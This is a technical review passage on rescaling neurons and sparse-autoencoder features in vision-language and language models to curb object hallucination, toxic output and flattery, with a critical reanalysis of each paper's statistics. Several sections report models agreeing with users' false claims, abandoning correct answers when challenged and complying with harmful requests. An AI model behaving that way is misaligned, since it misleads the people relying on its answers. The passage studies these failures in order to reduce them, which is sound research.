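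These cases show that a single feature can control whether the model reports an object, but not that suppressing the feature improves the model's perception, because the same edit also hides real objects. In a picture containing a dog and a chair, the team removed each of them from the model's description. The chair disappeared at a setting of −30, whereas the dog required settings as low as −100 because several features respond to different breeds and poses. Suppressing feature 3541 on every photograph would presumably hide real tennis balls as well, so avoiding this would require knowing beforehand which pictures lack a ball.

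Setting the "dog" feature to −10 also does more than remove it. The autoencoder never produces negative values, so a negative setting pushes the image's representation away from "dog" by an amount no ordinary picture would produce.

### Comparing clean and noisy images

Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS) is the team's automatic method. It runs the image encoder on the original picture and on a copy with heavy noise, then increases each feature by the difference:

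$$\tilde z = z_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{noisy}}) .$$

The team found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best. If a feature has a value of 8 on the clean image and 2 on the noisy one, its new value is 14. For any feature active on the clean image, this is the same as a scale factor of

$$s = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{z_{\text{noisy}}}{z_{\text{clean}}}\right) ,$$

which is 1.75 in this example. The factor is 2 for a feature that vanishes under noise, 1 for a feature that noise doesn't affect, and below 1 for a feature that noise strengthens. It depends on the image but, unlike the choice of features in *NeuronEye*, not on the question.

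CNS leaves ten features unchanged because they rank among the 20 most active on every image and respond to general textures. The team calls these features always-on and the others image-specific. CNS reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 55.1% to 51.2%, but only to 52.4% when it also changed the always-on features.

In the tennis photograph, the team manually suppressed the feature behind the invented ball. CNS could strengthen that mistake instead. The feature was active on the clean image, so if noise lowered it from 6 to 1, CNS would raise it to 11. CNS cannot distinguish a feature that matches the picture from one that is wrongly active if noise weakens both.

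#### Where the gains come from

CNS raised accuracy on POPE by 2.3 to 3.5 points in all five models and all three versions of the test. Lyu and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, but we can calculate from them the rates of "yes" answers for present objects ($y$) and absent objects ($f$). Half of the questions are about present objects, so accuracy is $(1 + y - f)/2$. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5.

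| Version | Accuracy | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 84.6 → 87.8 | 87 → 89 | 18 → 13 |
| popular | 81.3 → 84.7 | 87 → 91 | 24 → 21 |
| adversarial | 75.9 → 79.2 | 87 → 92 | 35 → 34 |

On the adversarial questions, most of the gain came from LLaVA-1.5 recognising more of the objects that were present. It still reported almost as many absent ones, so the edit did not make it favour "no". We would expect this if CNS strengthens every feature that fades under noise, including the wrong ones.

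Some of the figures are odd. The three versions differ mainly in their absent objects, so the rate of correct "yes" answers should be about the same in each. It is about the same for the unedited model, but with CNS it ranges from 89% to 92%. For Qwen-VL on the random version, the paper reports an accuracy of 88.2% and an F1 of 86.3, but a model with that accuracy must have an F1 of at least 86.7.

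In a further experiment, Lyu and colleagues set image-specific features to zero, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random version fell from 84.6% to 63.1%. Zeroing always-on or random features changed it by at most 0.3 points. They conclude that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. But the edit mostly made the model miss real objects, since the correct-"yes" rate fell from 87% to 50%, while the false-"yes" rate rose only from 18% to 24%. The random features are also an easy control to beat, because the team drew them from outside the 20 most active, where most features are already at or near zero.

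#### Sampling and the most likely answer

The team sampled each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% answers "no" one time in five. If "yes" is correct and amplifying features raises its probability to 90%, accuracy goes up even though "yes" was already the most likely answer.

This could explain much of the gain. Averaged over the three versions, LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 81.9 to 85.0. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, tested the same model without any edit, always taking the most likely word, and also got 85.0. Jayakumar and Thilak's audit found an average of 84.8, even though it used a compressed version of the model. Prompts may differ between the three papers, so the match could be partly a coincidence. Still, turning off random sampling is a sensible first step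 for anyone who wants fewer invented objects, because it needs no extra computation. CNS needs a second pass through the image encoder and takes 14% longer. Running CNS without random sampling would show how much it adds.

#### Captions and general ability

A model can avoid inventing objects in a caption by mentioning fewer objects, so a good test also counts how many real objects the caption covers, which yes-or-no questions can't do. AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), measures both. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) explains that it compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the picture. With CNS, AMBER's measure of invented objects fell from 7.8 to 7.1 while coverage of real objects rose from 51.0 to 52.4, so the captions did not become more accurate by leaving things out.

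The team also ran four general tests, and the scores rose slightly on all of them. Accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, went from 50.0% to 50.9%. The score on MM-Vet, which mixes several skills, went from 31.1 to 32.4. The tests found no sign of damage, which is better evidence than most of the earlier experiments provide. However, the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs, and random sampling could lower the unedited model's scores here, as it does on POPE.

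### Scaling down whole layers' outputs

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) rescaled much larger units, multiplying the entire output of selected attention parts and feed-forward blocks in the language model by a factor $s$. For a feed-forward block, this is about the same as scaling every neuron in the layer by $s$.

They selected the parts, which they call components, by activation patching on 1,000 questions from adversarial POPE. They ran the model normally, then again with enough noise on the image tokens to reduce its accuracy to chance. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one component's output to its value from the first run, and measured how much the correct answer's score recovered relative to the wrong answer's. This recovery is the component's indirect effect. Components with a clearly larger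 effect on correct answers form the "grounding pathway", and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinated answers form the "hallucination pathway". The hallucination pathway ranges from 6 components in InternVL3-8B to 30 in LLaVA-1.6.

As the paper describes this comparison, every correct answer is "no" and every hallucination is "yes". A component could therefore qualify because it behaves differently before the two words, even if it has nothing to do with absent objects. Adding questions about present objects, where "yes" is correct, would have separated hallucinating from answering "yes".

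The measured effects also don't fit the name "hallucination pathway" well. In Qwen3-VL, restoring one of these components moved the score towards the wrong answer by 0.53 on average when the model had answered correctly, and hardly moved it when the model had hallucinated. In four of the five models, restoring them on hallucinated questions moved the score slightly towards the right answer, whereas we would expect components that cause the mistake to move it towards the wrong one.

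#### Results on five models

The team tried factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on 100 questions. Among those that lowered accuracy by no more than two points, they kept the one that gave the fewest false claims. For LLaVA-1.6, halving all 30 components lowered accuracy on the test questions by 9 points, so they scaled only the strongest ones and chose how many in the same way. The table gives the results on adversarial POPE. The paper doesn't report the correct-"yes" rates, but they can be calculated from the other two columns if half of the questions are about objects in the image, as in the set used to choose the factors.

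| Model | Components and factor | Accuracy | False "yes" | Correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 × 0.25 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 85 → 78 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10 × 0.5 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 82 → 80 |
| Llama-3.2-V-11B | 20 × 0.5 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 88 → 74 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 × 0.5 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 92 → 78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 × 0.5 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 92 → 85 |

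Liu and colleagues describe this as reducing hallucination by up to 76% with minimal loss of accuracy. Both statements are true of Llama-3.2-V, whose false claims fell by 14 points, but the model also stopped recognising about 14 in every 100 objects that were in the picture. In every model, correct "yes" answers fell by at least as much as false ones.

The edit could still have improved the models' sight a little while also making them favour "no". Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It treats the model's leaning towards "yes" as two bell curves of equal width, one for present objects and one for absent ones. The distance between them is

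$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(y) - \Phi^{-1}(f) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A stronger habit of saying "no" moves the cut-off between the answers but leaves $d'$ unchanged. By this measure, Llama-3.2-V went from 2.1 to 2.3, Qwen3-VL from 2.4 to 2.5 and LLaVA-1.6 from 2.6 to 2.7, while both InternVL3 models stayed at about 2.4. With a few hundred questions, each value is uncertain by roughly 0.2. So there may be a small improvement in Llama-3.2-V, but most of the change looks like a shift towards "no".

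A more direct test, which doesn't assume bell curves, would be to subtract a constant from the unedited model's score for "yes" until it makes as few false claims as the edited model, and then compare how many present objects each recognises. If the edited model recognises no more, scaling the components works no better than subtracting a constant.

The choice of components matters. When the team scaled the same number of random components in three of the models, false claims rose by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Suppression therefore doesn't produce more "no" answers regardless of which components are scaled, but the results fit equally well with the chosen components simply favouring "yes".

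The changes involve few answers. In LLaVA-1.6, for example, the 40% reduction is a fall from 10 false claims to 6 out of 200. Some of the test results may also include the questions used to choose the factor. The paper says the team set aside 100 of 500 questions for that purpose and tested on the other 400. But no number of correct answers out of 400 gives an accuracy of 84.6%, whereas 423 out of 500 does. The figures for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-V and InternVL3-8B all fit 500 questions.

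#### Questions whose answer is always "no"

The team next applied the same factors to AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which cover whether an object exists, what attributes it has and how it relates to other objects. They used only questions whose correct answer is "no". The table gives the change in false claims in percentage points. A dash means a change of less than one point.

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
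|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 | – | −16.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −3.0 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-V-11B | −10.8 | −9.5 | −6.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 | −8.6 | −15.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | – | −1.5 | +1.0 |

False claims mostly fell, but they rose by 1.5 points in LLaVA-1.6 on attributes and by 1 point in InternVL3-14B on relations. With 400 questions per set, these increases amount to about six and four answers, so they could be due to chance.

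Liu and colleagues infer that hallucinations about objects and relations share components, while those about attributes partly depend on other components. The uneven pattern does suggest something more than a uniform push towards "no". Such a push should also have reduced false claims about attributes in Qwen3-VL, unless few of those answers were close between "yes" and "no". But without questions whose correct answer is "yes", we can't tell whether the 16.5-point reduction on relations reflects fewer hallucinations or a general tendency to deny relations.

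Another experiment in the same paper shows how misleading such a score can be. Setting the grounding pathway to zero made four of the five models stop using the image and answer "no" to all 100 POPE questions. They never claimed that an absent object was present, but their accuracy was exactly 50%. The same behaviour would get a perfect score on AMBER's "no" questions.

The team rejected the strongest version of a rival method, which adds a learned direction to attention heads, because it over-corrected towards "no". That version lowered InternVL3-8B's correct-"yes" rate from 92% to 73%. The team's own edit lowered the same model's rate to about 78%.

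Both studies included POPE questions whose answer is "yes", but neither reports the correct-"yes" rate for its own method. These rates turn out to be favourable for CNS, but they show the main side effect of the scaled components.

### Steering with fixed features

SSL (Steering LVLMs via SAE Latent Directions), the method of Hua and colleagues, uses two sparse autoencoder features for every question. To find them, the team had LLaVA-NeXT describe photographs and compared the features active at invented objects with those active at real ones. They kept the feature whose frequency differed most in each direction. SSL adds the "faithful" feature's direction to each image token and subtracts the "hallucinatory" one from each token of the answer:

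$$x_{\text{image}} \leftarrow x + \gamma\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{d_{\text{faithful}}}{\lVert d_{\text{faithful}}\rVert}, \qquad x_{\text{answer}} \leftarrow x - \gamma\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{d_{\text{hall}}}{\lVert d_{\text{hall}}\rVert} .$$

This is steering, since the size of the change doesn't depend on whether the feature is active. The change is also large, since with $\gamma = 0.6$ for LLaVA-NeXT, each token moves by 60% of its own length.

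SSL reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 41.1%, a larger drop than with CNS. On POPE, F1 changed by only −0.2 to +0.6 points in three models. The two directions came from LLaVA-NeXT but also worked in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. These language models were trained separately, so there is no obvious reason why a direction in one should have the same meaning in another. Steering along random directions of the same length would show whether the directions' meaning matters.

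The side effects appeared in open-ended answers, which GPT-4o rated for accuracy and detail. LLaVA-NeXT's detail rating fell from 6.03 to 5.27, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating fell from 5.33 to 4.72. InstructBLIP, which had the mildest setting, improved slightly on both. The test has only 60 questions, but an intervention that reduces invented objects could plausibly also make answers less detailed.

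*SAVE* (Park et al., 2025) chooses features with a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present, and steers along those that best indicate that the model is using the image. Its published code can also subtract features linked to hallucination, or do both at once.

The team behind *NeuronEye* ran both methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B as rivals to its own, which shows what they do to questions unrelated to hallucination.

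| Version | CV-Bench, all | Counting | Depth | Distance | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 78.5 | 67.1 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 87.2 |
| SSL | 77.6 | 66.2 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
| SAVE | 77.9 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 76.5 | 87.2 |

On CV-Bench, SSL scored 0.9 points below the unedited model and SAVE 0.6 points below, or about 24 and 16 fewer correct answers out of 2,638. About two-thirds of SSL's loss came from questions about depth, which POPE doesn't include. On RealWorldQA, a more general test, SSL scored 69.5% and SAVE 69.0%, compared with 68.5% for the unedited model. Neither method seems to have done much harm, but a rival team set them up, and a different strength or layer could have given other results.

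## Edits aimed at toxicity, false claims and flattery, and what else they changed

Suppressing parts of a model to stop it inventing objects also made it miss real ones. Similar trade-offs appear when researchers rescale neurons to reduce toxic language, made-up facts or flattery. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) suppressed neurons linked to toxic language in four vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, and the model kept about 93% of its score on MM-Vet, a general test of open-ended questions about images. The experiments on made-up facts and flattery used no images, so they provide only indirect evidence about VQA.

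### Scoring neurons by toxicity

SGM adapts AurA, an earlier method for text-only models. The team built 2,163 pairs of answers about images, each with a toxic answer and a harmless version of it written by GPT-4. To get the toxic answers, they asked three vision-language models to describe pictures in offensive language.

For each answer, they recorded every neuron's highest value over all image and text tokens, just before the nonlinearity. A neuron's score $a$ is the probability that this peak is higher for a randomly chosen toxic answer than for a randomly chosen harmless one. (This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC.) Suppose a neuron's peaks are 5, 4 and 2 on three toxic answers and 3, 1 and 1 on three harmless ones. The toxic peak is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so $a$ is 8/9, or 0.89. The score then sets the scale factor:

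$$s = 2\,(1-a) \ \text{ if } a > 0.5, \qquad s = 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The neuron in this example gets a factor of 0.22. The factor is 0 for a neuron that separates the two kinds of answer perfectly and 1 for a neuron that does no better than chance.

This rule changes a large share of the neurons, because even a neuron unrelated to toxicity has about an even chance of scoring above 0.5. But with 2,163 answers of each kind, chance would rarely produce a score above 0.52, which gives a factor of 0.96. Larger reductions therefore apply to neurons that separate the two sets. Some of these neurons may be responding to something other than toxicity, since swearing and GPT-4's prose differ in many other ways.

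Some neurons' activations may also shrink by more than their factor suggests, because the paper lists both the gate part and the linear part of gated neurons among the places where the factors apply. For example, if the gate part is 2 before the nonlinearity and the linear part is 1.5, the activation is 2.64. Multiplying both parts by 0.7 lowers it to 1.18, which is 45% of the original rather than 70%.

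### Toxic answers to prompts that ask for them

The team tested LLaVA-1.5 on 313 examples with new images, using prompts that tell the model to describe the picture offensively. After the edit, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 46% to 3% on plain images and from 44% to 6% on images that also contained slogans. Three human annotators found a similar drop, from 48% to 5%. The drop did not come from refusals, which went from 0.6% to 0.2%. ECSO, a rival method that checks the model's answer and rewrites it if necessary, raised refusals to 40.7%.

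The prompts were of the same kind as those that had produced the toxic answers used to find the neurons, so the result shows that the edit works on new pictures, but not that it prevents toxic language that arises in other ways. The edit may also have made the model worse at following any unusual instruction about style. Asking the edited model to describe a picture in the voice of a pirate would test this, as would damping random neurons by the same factors, but the paper reports neither test.

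In one printed example, the picture contained a toxic slogan, and the edited model wrote about peace and equality instead of repeating it. That side effect may be welcome in a description, but in VQA the same text would be a wrong answer to "What does the sign say?" Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low refusal rate doesn't measure mistakes in harmless discussions of sensitive topics, and they leave that test for future work.

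### General ability on MM-Vet

The table gives MM-Vet scores before and after the edit.

| Model | Overall | Recognition | Reading text | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 → 23.4 | 28.2 → 27.1 | 18.6 → 15.7 | 16.4 → 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 → 24.8 | 32.9 → 28.1 | 21.5 → 17.2 | 17.5 → 17.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 32.8 → 33.0 | 35.2 → 34.3 | 26.4 → 27.0 | 20.9 → 20.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 26.1 → 24.2 | 30.8 → 27.7 | 20.2 → 16.5 | 17.0 → 16.2 |

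The largest side effect was on reading text, where three of the four models lost between 16% and 20% of their score, although no model's overall score fell by more than 7%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's overall score fell by only 0.9 points, even though its recognition and reading scores each fell by more than four. The test's other skills might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't report scores for them.

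Scores on MM-Vet also depend on the set-up. Lyu and colleagues measured 31.1 for LLaVA-1.5 before their edit, which is six points above the figure here and a larger difference than any overall change in the table. The paper does not report how much scores vary between runs, so a change of one or two points is hard to interpret.

#### Factors learned from text alone

The team also applied AurA factors learned only from text to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of harmful answers was 6%, the same as with SGM, but the side effects were much larger. The model kept 78.7% of its MM-Vet score, compared with 92.9% with SGM. Its answers to the toxic prompts also became very short, with a median of 23 tokens (88 with SGM), and just over half were shorter than 50 tokens (1% with SGM). Some of the drop in harmful answers may therefore come from the model writing less.

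Wang and colleagues conclude that the factors should come from image–text data. The reason may be how SGM takes the peaks. Both answers in a pair are about the same picture, and the language model processes the image before the answer, so a neuron's activations at the image tokens should be the same for both. If the neuron peaks at an image token, the two answers get equal peaks and its score moves towards 0.5. SGM therefore leaves neurons that respond mainly to images almost unchanged. AurA's text-only data contains no image tokens, so AurA can strongly suppress a neuron that matters for vision if it also responds to swearing. Recomputing the SGM scores from text tokens only would show whether this explains the difference.

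### Neurons that predict false answers to text-only questions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons linked to made-up facts in six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Three of these models can also take images, but the team tested them only on text. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting that it didn't know. For each neuron $i$, they then measured the size of its contribution relative to the whole feed-forward block's output,

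$$\frac{\lVert a_i\, w_i \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_j a_j\, w_j \big\rVert} ,$$

and averaged it over the tokens that state the answer, such as a name or a date.

Next, they trained a classifier to predict from these values whether an answer was false. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons left with positive weights, so larger contributions from them make the classifier more likely to predict that an answer is false. The classifiers used between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's neurons. On new TriviaQA questions, where guessing would be 50% accurate, they were 70% to 84% accurate at identifying false answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

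#### Scaling up and down

The team multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested how this affected other behaviour. In one test, the model received questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers. In another, it received a passage that contradicts well-known facts. In a third, the user objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

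As the factor rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading passages, abandoned more correct answers and complied with more harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons had the opposite effect. If the reported slopes use the units of the graphs, compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of the scale factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so going from a factor of 0 to 3 would add about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves were uneven. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the share of correct answers abandoned first rose and then fell, perhaps because strong amplification took the activations outside their usual range.

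Gao and colleagues explain the pattern as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of the truth. Inventing an answer fits this description because it gives the user something, while saying "I don't know" does not. Over-compliance accounts for all of the test results with a single cause, but scaling these neurons might instead make the models worse at checking claims, which could produce much the same results. The experiments also have no random-neuron control, so they don't show how much scaling other equally active neurons would change compliance.

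The tests also count only the harmful side of compliance. FaithEval, the benchmark that supplied the passages, originally scored an answer as correct if it followed the passage, even when the passage contradicted common knowledge. Suppressing the H-Neurons therefore lowers accuracy for anyone who wants answers based on a document. Similarly, a model that relies less on its input might make more mistakes about photographs of unusual things, such as the black apple that LLaVA-1.5 called red. The test with objections counts correct answers that the model gave up but not wrong answers that it corrected, so a model that never changed its answers would get the best score.

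When choosing how many neurons to keep, the team guarded against one side effect by favouring sets whose suppression left performance on TriviaQA high. They still conclude that simple scaling isn't enough to control hallucination, because it is hard to reduce false answers without making the model less helpful.

#### Effects on the false answers themselves

None of these tests measures whether suppressing the neurons reduces ordinary factual mistakes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested this with neurons found in a similar way in three text-only models. Setting them to zero changed the share of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. The paper describes the neurons as good indicators of hallucination but a poor means of controlling it. An attempt to control medical hallucination also failed.

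*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that suppressing the selected neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But it also found that the classifier picks a few representatives from groups of neurons that tend to be active together, which could explain why suppression sometimes has so little effect. If ten neurons contribute equally to a false answer and the classifier keeps one of them, setting that neuron to zero removes only a tenth of their combined effect. The classifier's choice of neurons also depended on the questions, and it selected no neuron on all three datasets.

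### Doubling ten neurons to correct false premises

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tried to reduce it in two small language models, using text-only prompts. A typical prompt is "The capital of France is London, right?" To find the relevant neurons, they compared prompts that contain a false claim with matching prompts that contain a true one, and calculated

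$$I = \big[(e_{\text{No}} - e_{\text{Yes}}) \cdot w\big]\,\big(a_{\text{false}} - a_{\text{true}}\big) .$$

The first factor measures how strongly the neuron's output vector favours "No" over "Yes", and the second measures how much its activation differs between the two prompts. A neuron therefore ranks highly only if it responds differently to the claims and affects the first word of the answer. The team then doubled the activations of ten of the top neurons. The table shows how often the models corrected the false claim.

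| Model | Prompts | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 used to find the neurons | 9 (56%) | 14 (88%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 held out | 22 (44%) | 36 (72%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 98 (49%) | 126 (63%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 103 (52%) | 176 (88%) |

The 28-point gain on the held-out prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favorable case, where the edit corrected all 28 wrong answers and made 14 right answers wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 20. In the same model, the gain is half as large on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the prompts.

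The team checked very little for harm. They report that a factor of 5 made the text less coherent, but not how doubling the neurons affects general ability. Every test prompt also contains a false claim, so the test has the same weakness as the AMBER questions whose correct answer is always "no". This matters because the ranking favours neurons that affect the choice between "No" and "Yes". The edit may interfere less with true claims, since neurons that are less active on them have less effect there when doubled. Asking "The capital of France is Paris, right?" with the edit switched on would test whether the model still agrees with a true claim.

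The smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, abandoned 11 of 30 correct answers when the user challenged them, and none after the team ablated 20 neurons. But ablating ten neurons also stopped it from correcting any of the 200 false claims from TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same neurons make the model doubt whatever came before, leading it to correct a user's false claims but also to back down from its own correct answers. If so, doubling the neurons could make the model more likely to abandon correct answers, but the paper reports no such test.

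### When there is nothing to amplify

The same experiment shows that the smaller model stores the capital of France outside these neurons. After ablation, it answered the question about London with "Yes", but the rest of its answer gave Paris as the capital. Ablation had changed only how the answer began. Doubling the neurons' activations can presumably bring out a correction only if the model has stored the right answer.

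Akhtar and colleagues state this limit for amplification in general. Their method adds no information, so if GPT-2 has no representation of what a task requires, scaling can't create one. This follows from how scaling works, and they did not test it separately. They did test whether the model's initial confidence predicts the benefit, using 24,192 combinations of task, layer, number of neurons and scale factor. On tasks where the correct token started with a probability below 0.07, amplification raised that probability by an average of 28% of its initial value. Where it started above 0.10, the gain was rarely more than 7%.

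These gains are relative, which exaggerates the contrast. An edit that multiplies the odds of the right token by 1.28 raises a probability of 0.01 by 28%, but a probability of 0.5 by only 12%. The model's answer can also still be wrong after a large relative gain. GPT-2's initial probabilities on arithmetic were between 0.003 and 0.026, and even the largest reported gain, 70%, would raise 0.026 to only 0.044.

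Akhtar and colleagues argue that the arithmetic ability must be present but too weak, because the gains were consistent across settings. That is plausible, but low confidence alone can't distinguish a weak representation from a missing one. A VQA model that gives "purple" a low probability may have a weak signal for purple, which rescaling could amplify, or no signal at all.

### Units shared by language and vision-language models

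Results from text-only experiments matter for VQA because the language model inside a vision-language model usually began as a text-only model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original model remains in use. They paired five vision-language models with text-only models and ran each pair on maths problems with and without pictures. For each model, they listed the units whose removal changed a layer's output most consistently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 units on either list, or 74.5%. The overlap in the other pairs was between 48.0% and 71.5%.

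The two Qwen models' shared descent from Qwen2.5 probably explains most of this. There is no reason to expect two networks trained separately from scratch to use the same numbered unit for the same purpose. The result therefore suggests that training on images left much of the original language model's internal structure intact.

The overlap is less informative about neurons in particular, because Cui and colleagues also count single rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Most of the shared units are in the part of attention that produces keys, which determine how strongly other tokens attend to a token. Feed-forward neurons, the kind that the other experiments rescale, make up only a small part of the overlap.

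The team also set the shared units to zero in three of the vision-language models. Every score fell to zero, even on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would get some right. Removing the same number of random units from the same parts of the network did much less damage. Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are specific to multi-step reasoning. But a model that scores zero on everything has probably stopped producing usable answers, so these units may be necessary for any output.

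Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the units have similar functions in both kinds of model. They moved the shared units' weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B part of the way towards those of the text-only maths model. One score on MathVista, a test of maths problems with images, rose from 48.8 to 53.3, while the POPE score hardly changed (86.2 to 86.5). In LLaVA-NeXT, the same MathVista score rose by only 0.7 points.

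A vision-language model has therefore probably inherited neurons that affect how readily it agrees with the user. The H-Neurons give some further support, because three of the models that have them can take images and because the neurons seem to survive additional training. The classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained on chat models also worked on the same models before chat training, and chat training changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Training on images could change them more. The AurA factors learned from text are more direct evidence, because they also reduced toxic answers in LLaVA-1.5, though they greatly weakened its other abilities.

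An edit for VQA could make the model more agreeable as well as more accurate if it amplifies such neurons. HONES seems particularly prone to this because it learned its factors from questions with known answers and never rewarded the model for objecting to a question. None of the VQA experiments measured agreement with false premises, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues used images. A simple test would be to ask what colour the dog's collar is in photographs without a dog, and count how often the model names a colour before and after the edit. Asking the same question about photographs that do show a dog with a collar would reveal whether the edited model has started to object to valid questions too.

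## Neurons that predict an answer without controlling it

Gao and colleagues could predict from a few neurons whether an answer was false, but when another group set similar neurons to zero, the share of false answers hardly changed. A neuron's activation can predict the answer even if changing the activation doesn't change the answer. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warned that ranking neurons with a classifier finds information that a model encodes but may not use. Several experiments from 2026 measured both how well neurons predicted answers and how much changing them affected those answers in the same models.

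### Three diagrams for one observation

Suppose a neuron in LLaVA is active whenever the model answers "yes" to "Is there a dog in the image?" If arrows run from cause to effect, at least three diagrams fit this observation:

| Diagram | Activation predicts the answer | Changing the activation changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog in picture → neuron → "yes" | yes | yes |
| neuron ← dog in picture → "yes" | yes | no |
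| dog in picture → "yes" → neuron | yes | no |

In the middle row, the dog activates the neuron, but other neurons produce the answer. In the bottom row, the neuron becomes active only after the model has written "yes". Recorded activations could look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires editing the neuron's activation.

A classifier can even rely on a neuron that doesn't respond to dogs. Suppose neuron A's activation is 1 when the image contains a dog and 0 otherwise, plus background noise, and neuron B's activation is the same noise alone. Subtracting B from A removes the noise and detects dogs perfectly, so the classifier gives B as much weight as A. An edit along the direction of these weights is partly wasted, because it also changes B.

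Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on text in three language models, using the directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false answers, and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects for that variation, as subtracting B does. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference $\Delta\mu$. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was.

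### Wrong answers to medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave questions from four medical datasets to four text-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the neurons of one layer to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

With 500 random neurons from the layer, the classifier's AUROC was at most 0.007 lower than with selected neurons. Selected neurons were clearly better only in sets of fewer than about 50. The group concludes that the signal is spread over many neurons that carry much the same information.

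Part of this signal probably comes from the type of question. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of the questions from a US licensing exam wrong, but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. Based on the published counts, a classifier that ranked questions only by their dataset's error rate would reach an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron. The actual classifier reached 0.80, but only 0.58 on the licensing exam alone. This fits the middle row of the table, because the type of question affects both the activations and the chance of an error. Changing neurons that encode the type is unlikely to correct an answer.

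Llama 3.1 is a better test because recognising the dataset alone would give 0.67, well below the reported 0.86. The classifier also reached at least 0.78 within each dataset.

The group then edited activations on the held-out 20% of questions, using the neurons with the largest contributions, the main direction along which the activations vary, and the difference between the averages for wrong and correct answers. Editing selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, selected neurons had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger edits did not make correct answers more likely.

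Vankadaru and colleagues point out that they mainly edited the layer where detection worked best and kept the answers short, so edits to several layers could still work. Some comparisons also had little chance of finding an effect. For example, Llama 3.1 made only 89 errors on the automatically generated questions, which leaves about 18 in the held-out part.

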